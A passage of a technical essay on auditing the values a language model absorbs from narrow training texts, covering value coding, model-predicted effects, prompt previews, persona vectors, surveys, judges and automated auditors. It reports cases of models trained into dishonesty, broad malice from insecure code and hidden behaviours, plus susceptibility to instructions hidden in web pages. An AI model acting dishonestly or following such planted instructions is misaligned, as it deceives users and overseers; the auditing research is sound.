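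The improvement in Opus 4.8 is weak evidence by itself, because the two models may differ in many other ways. The main evidence for a causal link is an investigation that Anthropic hasn't described. A stronger public test would compare two copies of one model, trained identically except for the business material.

Anthropic reports that without the training, Opus 4.8 earned less in the simulation because it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. *Claude Opus 4.8*, an online review of the system card, suggests that removing the training may also have made the model easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in web pages or files. If so, the training had produced useful wariness along with the dishonesty. A developer who tested only for business success would have seen a reason to keep the training.

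### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more trivial habit in much more detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No falling test score or unusual training statistic pointed to the change. OpenAI found it in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and the company checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word to be included in the check, which showed that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

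OpenAI didn't consider this alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 produced a larger increase, a second analysis found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. This reward applied only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This finding suggests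 that developers can pass a habit from one model to the next by reusing a model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning them. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts that the explanation came out after Wired reported on that instruction.

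OpenAI took months to find the cause, even though it had the training data, the rewards, an enormous number of conversations to search and an unusual word to count. A model that has learned to put patients before their families would still use "patient", "family" and "should" about as often as before, so counting single words would be unlikely to reveal the change.

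## How can the texts be audited before training?

OpenAI traced the source of the goblin references in its models' outputs only after users had been reading them for months. A trainer can look for problems before training by having people code the texts for values, asking a language model to predict the effects of training on them, putting a few of them in a prompt, or measuring how the starting model represents them internally. Nobody seems to have compared the results of any of these methods with what a model then learned from a real scholar's papers.

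### Coding a sample for values

The auditor needs a random sample of passages, at least two coders, and a written scheme that defines each value and gives examples. The coders practise together, then separately code the same batch of passages so that the auditor can measure how well they agree. If they agree well enough, they divide up the rest, and the auditor then counts the passages in the whole sample that express each value.

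The sample has to be large enough to include the rarer values. If a value appears in 3% of passages, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

Coders who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so auditors use a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For two coders, D_o is the share of passages on which they disagreed, and D_e is the share on which they would disagree by chance, given how often they used each code. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

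Suppose two coders read ten passages and mark whether each one treats economic efficiency as good. Both mark yes on four and no on four, and they disagree on the other two, so D_o is 0.2. Ten of their twenty marks are yes and ten are no. D_e is the probability that two marks drawn at random would differ, which is 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19), or about 0.53. Alpha is therefore about 0.62.

Suppose they look for fairness in the same passages. Both mark no on eight, and only one marks yes on each of the other two. They again agree on 80% of the passages. But only two of the twenty marks are yes, so D_e falls to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06, which suggests that the coders can't identify fairness.

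Alpha doesn't help with a premise that runs through the whole corpus. If both coders mark yes on every passage, D_o and D_e are both zero and alpha is undefined. Coders who overlook the same premise will also agree that it is absent from every passage where they miss it.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) used this method on data for training assistants. They searched nine journals in philosophy and science studies for articles on human values and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five researchers, including Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani nationals, then coded 6,501 items from conversations released by Anthropic. On the 200 items that all five coded, their agreement (alpha) was 0.85. Birhane and colleagues' readers agreed much less, but they were looking for 59 values in long papers.

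Information seeking accounted for 37% of the items, wisdom and knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%. At a minute per item, the coding would have taken one person about 108 hours. To cover more data, the team trained a small model on the coded items and had it label about 410,000 others from three datasets. When people checked 500 of its labels, 84% were correct. The model did worst on empathy and well-being, which the team attributes to a scarcity of examples. But justice had even fewer examples and the model did best on it, so empathy and well-being may be harder to define.

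The scheme's main weakness is that its labels often record a conversation's topic but not which side it takes. In one item, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests changing the definition of a woman. The coders labeled this as civility and tolerance. Obi and colleagues cite the item as one that could teach a model to cause harm, but someone who saw only the totals would have counted it as an example of tolerance.

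Comparing the replies shows the same weakness. Each conversation in the Anthropic data comes with a reply that people preferred and one that they rejected, and preference training teaches a model the difference. The scheme found almost no difference between the two sets. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both, while wisdom and knowledge made up 33.8% of the preferred set and 33.7% of the rejected set. The team didn't train an assistant on the data to see whether its values followed the counts, and these figures give little reason to expect that they would.

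An auditor of a scholar's papers should have coders record the position a passage takes and whether the author argues for it or assumes it. The codes should also include values the field seldom mentions, since otherwise nobody will record their absence. A 2025 scheme for research abstracts, with ten values such as openness and usability, is a better starting point than one designed for chatbot conversations. At least one coder should come from outside the field.

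### Asking a model to predict the effects

Coding the texts shows what they contain, but not how training on them will change a model. To predict this, an auditor can give a capable language model a random sample of the training examples and ask how training on them would change an assistant. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a leading model was better than machine-learning researchers at picking the effect from a list, but auditing models did much worse without a list.

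The wording of the request matters. When Ye and colleagues asked the model for predictions without giving it a list of options, they told it that some datasets cause no notable change and that finding nothing was a correct answer. They also asked it to name a specific behaviour, not just a subject area. In their multiple-choice request, they told it that every dataset had a confirmed effect and that it must choose an option even if it was guessing. That wording suits a test in which the researchers know the answer, but in a real audit it would encourage false alarms.

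Some of their other instructions are worth borrowing. They told the model that an overlap in subject matter was weak evidence and a shared outlook was stronger, and that it should look for patterns across many examples, including what the texts leave out. For a narrow corpus, a request might read:

> An assistant will be fine-tuned on texts like these. List up to four ways its answers would change on subjects the texts never discuss, starting with the most likely. For each, give a question, the answers you would expect before and after training, your confidence, and the passages that led you to expect the change. If you expect no change, say so.

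Asking for answers before and after training makes the predictions testable. A prediction that the assistant "will become more individualist" is hard to check, but the trainer can test whether the finished model tells the widow that selling the farm is her decision alone. The request doesn't mention the author or a suspected bias, because a model told to look for free-market bias will probably report some. The trainer could separately ask which premises all the texts share and who might reject them.

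A few such requests cost very little, so the auditor can repeat them with different samples and models. Ye and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better at the task. All the datasets in their tests were known to cause side effects, so the accuracy figures don't show how often a model predicts a change that doesn't happen. The auditor should therefore also send the same request with a matched control corpus.

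The prediction may also depend on which model the trainer plans to use. The researchers found their datasets by training one small model, then trained five others on each dataset. The target behaviour appeared in all five for 72% of the datasets. This rose to 84% for datasets whose effects the auditing models had predicted correctly, and fell to 53% for those that every auditing model got wrong. The effects that are hardest to predict from the text therefore seem to depend more on which model is trained.

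### Previewing the effects in a prompt

The auditor can also use the few-shot comparison in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* to preview how the texts might affect the starting model. The auditor puts five random training examples in the prompt as if they were the model's own earlier answers, asks about subjects the examples don't cover, and measures how much the answers change. The auditor then repeats this with four more random sets.

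The prompt should tell the model to keep the same outlook on all topics, because the examples have less effect without that instruction. Putting the examples in one block of instructions worked about as well as presenting them as earlier turns in the conversation. Describing the author worked less well than showing examples. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that it was an economist who emphasised market efficiency, its tone changed more than its views did.

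With 100 questions and five answers to each, the preview takes 2,500 short answers, plus 500 from the model without examples. Running it on a matched control corpus takes another 2,500 and helps separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of academic prose.

Graham and colleagues tested the preview on two datasets made by other researchers. On one of them, the set of consciousness claims, the preview averaged 27.4% across 20 attitudes, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%. An instruction to pretend to be conscious produced a much higher figure, 82.3%.

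The preview's overall estimate was close partly because large errors in both directions cancelled out. On a typical attitude, the preview was wrong by about 14 percentage points. It predicted a 50% rate of approval for AI systems that improve themselves, but the rate after fine-tuning was 94%. For sadness at the end of a conversation, it predicted 2%, and the rate after fine-tuning was 24%. The preview therefore predicted fairly well how much the model would change overall, but not which attitudes would change most.

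The other dataset was the insecure code that makes models broadly malicious. Both models answered eight open questions, with lower scores for more malicious answers. The model with code examples in its prompt averaged 94.2, and the fine-tuned model averaged 87.8. Most of the gap came from a question about what the model would wish for, on which they scored 98 and 66 respectively. Graham and colleagues say the preview was correct not to reproduce the malice, since a prompt can't override safety training, but an auditor who relied on it would have had no warning of what fine-tuning would do.

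A negative preview shows only that a handful of examples doesn't change the starting model's outputs while its earlier training is intact. Fine-tuning could still be unsafe, because it can weaken that earlier training and because hundreds of examples can together cause a shift that five can't.

The result also depends on the model's existing lean. The preview did much better with left-leaning economics, which matches GPT-4.1's lean, than with right-leaning economics, where it got the direction wrong on criminal justice. It also got the direction wrong for the classical snob's answers, which moved the model left when used in a prompt but weakly right when used for fine-tuning. A positive preview therefore deserves more weight than a negative one, but even its direction can be wrong.

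A small trial run of the training may be worth the effort. The same researchers trained 16 low-rank adapters for Gemma 3 12B on a single graphics processor in about 1.3 hours, roughly five minutes each. But Gemma's views shifted less than GPT-4.1's, so a trial on a small model can miss effects that appear in a larger one.

### Projecting the texts onto persona vectors

Lambert describes a way to screen training examples one at a time, using the persona vectors that researchers compute for traits such as flattery. For each training question, the starting model also writes its own answer. The trainer runs both answers through the model and calculates how far they differ in the direction of the trait:

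d = (h_text − h_own) · v / |v|

Here h_text is the model's average activation over the training answer, h_own is its average over its own answer, v is the persona vector and |v| is its length. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The flattery vector in the earlier example was (0.8, 0, 0.1), and its length is about 0.81. If the training answer's average is (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) and the model's own is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the difference is (0.4, 0, 0) and d is about 0.40. A positive d means the training answer is more flattering than what the model would have written.

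The trainer sorts the examples by d, reads those with the highest values, and decides whether to rewrite or remove them. According to Lambert, this catches examples that a language model misses when it filters the text by reading it. A scholar's raw papers don't come with questions for the starting model to answer, so the trainer would have to write questions or compare the papers with passages from a matched control.

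A vector can identify a trait very accurately and still be a poor guide to what training will do. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of how teaching a model false facts can make it misbehave, used eight vectors for undesirable traits in Qwen3.6-27B. The vectors perfectly separated held-out responses with the trait from those without it. The researchers then used them to compare two kinds of corpus for teaching the false facts. The two kinds hardly differed on overconfidence, scheming and making things up, and the kind the researchers expected to look worse often scored lower on evil and callousness. Only sycophancy differed consistently across the facts, and the researchers considered it the hardest trait to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

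Fine-tuning also tends to move a model's activations in a common direction, whatever the texts contain. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 copies of a small base model, each trained to show a different trait. On 50 neutral prompts, about half the size of each copy's shift lay along a direction all the copies shared. Even copies trained on opposite traits didn't move in opposite directions. The paper measured shifts after training rather than scores for texts, but its results are a good reason to compare any projection with one from a matched control. A low score for humility, for example, may not mean the text will make a model arrogant.

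Once the vectors exist, screening takes little more than having the model answer the training questions and read the texts. Making and checking the vectors takes more computing time. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that fully testing one vector, at five layers of the model and six strengths, takes about 13 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes skipping this test for traits the model already shows strongly, which would have excluded 40% of traits in one model and 56% in another. Assumptions the assistant already makes, such as that adults should decide for themselves, may well be among the traits skipped. For a few traits, including some failings of clinicians, the models refused to write the examples needed to make the vector.

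Somebody has to choose the traits, which is the most serious limit for this purpose. As *Knowingly Wrong* points out, its eight vectors can't flag a corpus whose fault nobody anticipated. Yu and colleagues' vectors for moral concerns such as care and loyalty would widen the search, but they still cover only a few such concerns.

### One economist's collected papers

Suppose a finance ministry wants to fine-tune an assistant on sixty papers by one labour economist, about a million tokens. In several of them, she argues that taxes on capital do more harm than good. She also makes three assumptions without arguing for them: that people's choices show what is good for them, that interviews can't establish causes, and that only paid work counts as work. Nobody seems to have run all four audits on one corpus, so the table shows what the evidence suggests each would find.

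| Assumption | Coding | Model's prediction | Preview | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital do more harm than good | Finds the view, not its spread | Probably finds both | Finds the view, may miss its spread | Only with a left–right vector |
| Choices show what is good for people | Needs a coder from another field | Possible, if asked about shared premises | Possible, with the right question | Only with a vector made for it |
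| Interviews can't establish causes | Finds it if coders record the evidence used | Likely | Likely, with a question about methods | Only with a vector made for it |
| Only paid work counts as work | Misses it without a code for care | Possible, if asked what is missing | Possible, with an open question | Very likely misses it |

The ministry may already know about the tax view, which is easy to find, but it needs to know whether the assistant will also become harsher on crime. A language model would probably predict this shift, because the link between free-market economics and conservative politics is familiar. But the preview could easily give false reassurance, as it did for GPT-4.1 with the right-leaning economics answers.

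She relies on the premise about choices whenever she measures a policy's benefit by what people would pay for it. Another economist coding the papers would probably record only a finding about benefits. A public health researcher, who is used to smokers wishing they had never started, would be more likely to notice the premise. The preview could also reveal it, but only if a question is about something like a ban on slot machines.

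The economist's view of interviews shows mainly in their absence from her papers. No single paper is suspicious, since an economist can reasonably analyse tax records without interviewing anyone. But if the coders record the kind of evidence each paper uses, they will count sixty statistical studies and no interviews. The trainer can then ask the previewed model how a town should evaluate its night bus, to see whether it suggests interviewing riders.

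The omission of unpaid care is the hardest to find because the papers contain no passage about it to code or project. The trainer could repeatedly ask the starting model to list twenty consequences of closing a day centre for the elderly, with and without her papers in the prompt. If most lists produced without the papers include the time relatives would spend on care, and few produced with them do, the trainer has found the omission. Even if it appears equally often in both, fine-tuning could still remove it from the model's answers.

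## How can a trained model be questioned about its values?

The finance ministry in the last example could read all sixty papers closely and still miss an assumption. Once it has trained its assistant, it can question the assistant and compare the answers with those of the starting model and a matched control. The questions can take several forms, which don't all measure the same thing.

### Opinion surveys

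Giving a model a survey that people have already answered shows whose opinions its answers resemble. The World Values Survey, whose seventh wave covered 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, asks "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). In China, 52% of people answered 1, while in the United States 39% answered 10. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had three open models each answer the question as 63 kinds of person, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education.

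They compared the distributions of answers using the normalised Wasserstein distance:

W = (1/9) Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of answers at or below k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to k = 9. W is the average distance the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the longest possible move, nine steps. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10. A model that always answers 5 nearly matches the group's average of 5.5, but W is 0.5, because half the answers are four steps away and half are five. Bielik, a Polish model, similarly answered 5 about 90% of the time when answering as the American man, while 37% of the real men answered 10, giving a W of 0.365.

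None of the models matched people from its home country best, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B matched Chinese people worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on other survey answers from the five groups it had matched worst. Its distance on the question about God fell by 16.8%, and it matched all five groups better. But its worst matches were now elderly Chinese people instead of Americans. An auditor who rechecked only the original five groups would have missed this change.

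OpinionQA, a similar resource for the United States, contains 1,498 questions from Pew surveys with the answers of different demographic groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used it to see how the balance of opinion in training data affects a model. They kept only questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three base models on reworded versions of some of these questions, varying each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. The agreement score for Democrats is

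agreement = D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican answer.

The models exaggerated the imbalance in the data when answering questions the training had covered. Their answers to other questions shifted in the same direction, but less, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied about 70% of the training answers. An auditor who asks only about the subjects a corpus covers may therefore overestimate its effect on other subjects. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, so the auditor should test a model in the mode its users will use.

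Surveys don't cover many assumptions. For example, no national poll asks whether fourteen interviews can show how common a practice is. The auditor can still compare the trained model with its control, because that comparison doesn't require human answers.

### Moral questionnaires and forced choices

Other instruments measure moral judgements. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short scenarios from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

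Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The ratings of larger and more capable models tended to differ more from the human ratings. Kirgis cautions that he had only one human sample and few scenarios, and that his study can't show which stage of training caused the differences. He also cites work by Nunes and colleagues, who found that models' answers to these scenarios were inconsistent with their answers to an older questionnaire based on the same theory. That questionnaire asks how relevant a consideration is to moral judgement in general, so a model can endorse loyalty there and still excuse the employee.

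One way to question a model about its values is to make it choose between two actions in a moral dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this with 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages who can be saved only by killing the gang's leader, and the model must choose between killing him and refusing. The researchers posed each dilemma in three forms, with the actions in both orders, and repeated each version ten times. They averaged the 60 answers so that no single format decided the result.

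They then changed one detail at a time, spelling out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing the strangers with the chooser's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the family version had the largest effect (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8.3), whereas most models were affected more by the benefits than by any other change. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react to the changes as people did.

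Paired dilemmas like these could reveal a shift that a single question would not. After training on bioethics papers, a model might give the same answer about a stranger's case as it did before, but give less weight to a patient being the user's mother.

### Open questions and prepared answers

Open questions are closer to ordinary use, but someone has to score the answers, and researchers usually have another language model do it. Khetan and Khetan (2026) wrote 20 role-play scenarios for *PoliticsBench*, each with four stages that put increasing pressure on the model. One begins when the user's city becomes a sanctuary city, meaning that it limits its help with immigration enforcement, and a friend says "We must protect our neighbors." The model has to describe what it is thinking and feeling. Three judge models scored the answers for ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority,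 and the researchers combined the scores into a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal).

Seven of the eight models tested averaged between 25 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not reliably different from zero. The models also took firmer positions in the scenarios than in response to direct questions, with average commitment of 4.47 across the stages compared with 3.08 for direct questions, on a scale from 0 to 5.

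An auditor can avoid both the judge and the model's reluctance to take sides by writing two answers in advance and comparing how probable the model finds them. The earlier experiment on the wording of animal-welfare passages used this method. One item asks whether consumers should switch from caged to cage-free eggs. Answer A calls cage-free eggs the right ethical choice, and answer B accepts that caged hens suffer but says that the cost of change outweighs this. The preference score is

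s = (log p(A)) / n_A − (log p(B)) / n_B

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole answer and n is the number of tokens in it. Without the division, the longer answer would usually lose simply because it has more tokens to predict. A positive score means the model prefers A, as both models in that experiment did on most items before any fine-tuning.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences works on base models, which may not answer questions. But the comparison shows only which sentence is more likely, and the model might generate neither on its own.

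### The effect of wording, order and format

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the main objection to such questionnaires, that the answers depend on how the questions are asked. They found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, ten of which had pressed the models to pick one of the test's four answers. When they gave ten models the same options without that pressure, four never made a valid choice, and no model made one more than 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, the models emphasised in 95 that they couldn't express an opinion, and gave arguments for both sides in 63.

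Small changes in the question's wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions in 2020. The results also differed when answers were open-ended.

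Newer tests suggest that the order of the options matters more than the wording. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made seven kinds of change to factual questions and to questions about values, including items from the World Values Survey. They measured consistency, the share of versions of a question that received the model's most common answer:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value questions |
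|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

A consistency of 0.328 is very low, because if four options rotate so that each comes first once, a model that always picks the first option scores 0.25 regardless of their content. Some models seem to do nearly this. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for some orderings of three-option OpinionQA questions, two models gave answers that hardly depended on the question.

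Fine-tuning doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to the order of the answer scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to represent demographic groups with a model that was only prompted to represent them. Reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 with both methods, probably because they shared a small base model that was very sensitive to order. A shift that large could easily hide the effect of a corpus.

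If the habit is equally strong in the trained model and the control, comparing them largely cancels it out. But training on questions and answers might also change how a model handles options, so the auditor should give every model the same mixture of wordings and show each option equally often in each position. The auditor can learn little about values from a result that appears in only one format.

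### Survey answers and advice

A model can also answer a survey consistently but still give advice that doesn't fit its answers. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, training against conformity lowered the models' ratings of conformity but didn't change their verdicts on Reddit posts as expected. The survey alone would have suggested that the value had transferred to those verdicts.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 models said they valued with what they chose in dilemmas. They first asked the models to rank pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to choose every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends"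 or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, which removed its weakest preferences from the first ranking.

When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, because so few clear choices remained. Forcing a choice had made these models' preferences look stronger than they were. An auditor who does this may mistake a slight change in a weak preference for a change in the advice users receive. Reporting how often each model declines would help, since training on a corpus might mainly make a model take sides more often.

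The safest test resembles the model's actual use. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 templates for writing requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. This gives about 2.49 million prompts. If the finance ministry wants its assistant to draft briefings, the ministry would learn more from asking the assistant for 200 briefings than from giving it the Political Compass test.

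### Judges with their own leanings

Realistic requests produce long answers, which again require a judge. Khetan and Khetan tested their three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response. The balanced one should have scored about zero, but the judges gave it an average of 15.5, towards the liberal end. Relative to that score, the seven left-leaning models are only about 9 to 23 points to the left, and Grok is about 23 points to the right. This correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced response, but it moves Grok from the most neutral position to one of the two furthest from balance.

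A constant error like this cancels out when the same judge scores the trained model and its control, but an error that depends on prose style does not. For example, the wellness-magazine answers received higher scores for credulity even on questions about hobbies. Graham and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge versions of itself for their Δ measure, which adds the risk that judge and model share a blind spot.

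*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, took the precaution of using a main judge from a different model family than the models under test. Its main conclusions held up when the researchers rescored every pair of responses with a second judge, hid the countries' names in one check, and compared the scores with those of human annotators.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are looking for the right thing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that OpenAI's instructions for judging political bias rely on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", whose meaning varies between political traditions. Two judges may agree because they learned the same tradition's meaning. A narrower question, such as whether the answer tells the patient's sons before the patient, is less open to interpretation.

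### A false alarm about vocabulary

A score can also rise because a model has learned the right words. Researchers studying the wording of animal-welfare passages found this mistake in an early version of their experiment. They had fine-tuned models on different styles of passage, then measured how well each model predicted a text favourable to animals. Training on passages with moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect, as did training on passages that hedged.

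But the moral passages happened to share more words with the test text, such as "cruelty", than the matching neutral passages. A model that had just seen "cruelty" many times would predict the word better in any text, even one arguing that the cruelty was acceptable. When the researchers added a second text with matching vocabulary and compared the model's predictions on both texts, the apparent effects disappeared.

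They then switched to the pairs of prepared answers, which reach different conclusions in nearly the same vocabulary. Moral vocabulary did affect the results of that test, so the false alarm discredits the first measure but leaves the original idea open. An auditor of the bioethics model could do the same by writing two answers that both mention the patient's autonomy and her family's wishes, but only one of which puts autonomy first.

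### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor writes 200 questions about family decisions, such as whether a widow should consult her children before selling the farm. She counts how often each model says the decision belongs to one person alone. The starting model says so 40 times (20%), and the model trained on a bioethics journal says so 64 times (32%). For two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n answers, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

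(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The rise is 12 points, with an interval from about 3.5 to 20.5. Chance variation in the answers is therefore unlikely to explain it, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the trained model differs from the starting model.

She can't yet attribute these answers to the journal's assumptions. A matched control model, trained on an equal amount of kidney research, gives the individualist answer 50 times (25%). The bioethics model's rate is 7 points higher, but the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 16 points. That range includes both a substantial effect from the bioethics corpus and no effect beyond that of medical prose in general.

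The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so asking 800 instead of 200 would halve it. If the excess stayed at 7 points, the new interval would run from about 2.6 to 11.4 and exclude zero. Asking the original 200 questions four times each would help less, because the results would still depend on those particular questions. If all the models answer the same questions, she can also compare them question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval than the formula above.

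Asking a model more questions cannot show what another training run would have produced. Suppose the auditor trains four more copies on each corpus, changing only the random order of the texts. The five bioethics copies score 32%, 27%, 35%, 24% and 30%, and the five controls score 25%, 29%, 22%, 31% and 26%. The averages are 29.6% and 26.6%, a difference of 3 points, which is smaller than the difference between the original pair. An interval based on the variation between copies runs from about −3 to 9 points.

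The auditor should also decide which topics count before she sees any answers. If she tests 20 unrelated topics on which the corpus had no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she reported only the topic that seemed to change, she would be presenting a chance result as an effect of the corpus. She could instead name family decisions as the main test and treat any surprise on other topics as a hypothesis to check with new questions.

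However, a list of questions fixed in advance can detect only what somebody thought to include. Questions about families wouldn't show that the bioethics model had also started to treat fourteen interviews as proof of how common a practice is. OpenAI measured the spread of goblin mentions in ChatGPT's responses only because a researcher happened to notice a few.

### Auditors that write their own questions

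An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model, reads the answers, and proposes patterns to investigate. *AuditBench* (2026) tests such auditors on models with hidden behaviours. Its instructions treat "The model is biased" as a bad guess, because a good guess must name a specific behaviour, such as inserting arguments for nuclear energy. A separate model marks a guess as correct only if it captures the core of the hidden behaviour.

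A simpler approach is to ask the trained model what has changed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses prompts that ask a fine-tuned model to compare its behaviour on some subject with that of its base model. The model's answer can suggest what to test, but it needs checking like any other guess.

Automated auditors raise many false alarms. A few striking answers can easily lead an agent to report a pattern that isn't real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods, including asking the model directly and having an agent adapt its questions while keeping a research log. They retested each reported pattern with 100 more queries and estimated the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real. The estimates ranged from about 0.4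 to 1.

Their remedy is to spend half of the queries on finding patterns and half on testing them with fresh queries. A statistical test of the fresh answers gives a p-value for each pattern, which they convert into an e-value:

E = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses beforehand. An e-value is like the winnings of someone who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the bettor can expect to end with no more than $1 on average. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50.

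The auditor ranks the patterns by e-value and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which

k × E_k / K ≥ 1/α

Here E_k is the kth largest e-value, K is the maximum number of patterns she will test, and α is the false discovery rate she will tolerate. With 20 patterns and a tolerated rate of 10%, a pattern accepted on its own needs an e-value of at least 200, but if she accepts four, each needs only 50 or more.

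This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with DISCO, which adjusts the threshold to the number of patterns the auditor actually tests.

Their tasks were much simpler than finding a moral premise. One was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They also looked for patterns in a single model, whereas an auditor of a narrow corpus needs to find differences between the trained model and its control. She could adapt the method by asking both models the fresh questions. For example, if an agent noticed that the finance ministry's assistant never mentions unpaid care, she could ask both models about 200 proposed cuts to public services and compare how often each mentions unpaid care.

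The agent still has to flag the answers as odd before it investigates them. If it shares the assumption that adults decide alone, it may not flag an answer telling the widow that the farm is hers to sell. Showing it unlabelled answers from the trained model and the control side by side, and asking only how the two sets differ, would make it rely less on its own assumptions about what is normal.

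## How can a value be located inside a model or traced to particular texts?

An auditor that questions a model, even an automated one, can examine only the answers to the questions it asks. Access to the model's activations lets an auditor look for changes without choosing a subject first. An auditor who finds a change may also want to know which texts caused it, so that the trainer can remove or balance them.

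### Comparing activations before and after training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning by running both on text unrelated to the training. They gave the two models the same 10,000 passages and recorded the activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

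δ_j = average of (h_trained,j − h_start,j)

where h is the activation at that position and the average runs over all the passages. The passages cover many subjects, so changes specific to one passage mostly cancel out. What remains is whatever fine-tuning added to the model's processing of any text at all. Unlike a persona vector, this calculation doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular trait.

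The researchers turned these numbers into words in two ways. The first was to insert δ into a prompt that pairs each of several words with itself. This pattern leads the model to repeat the last item, so it produces tokens related to whatever δ represents. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

The second way was steering. They added a multiple of δ to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. They gave the same request to a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and its steered answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

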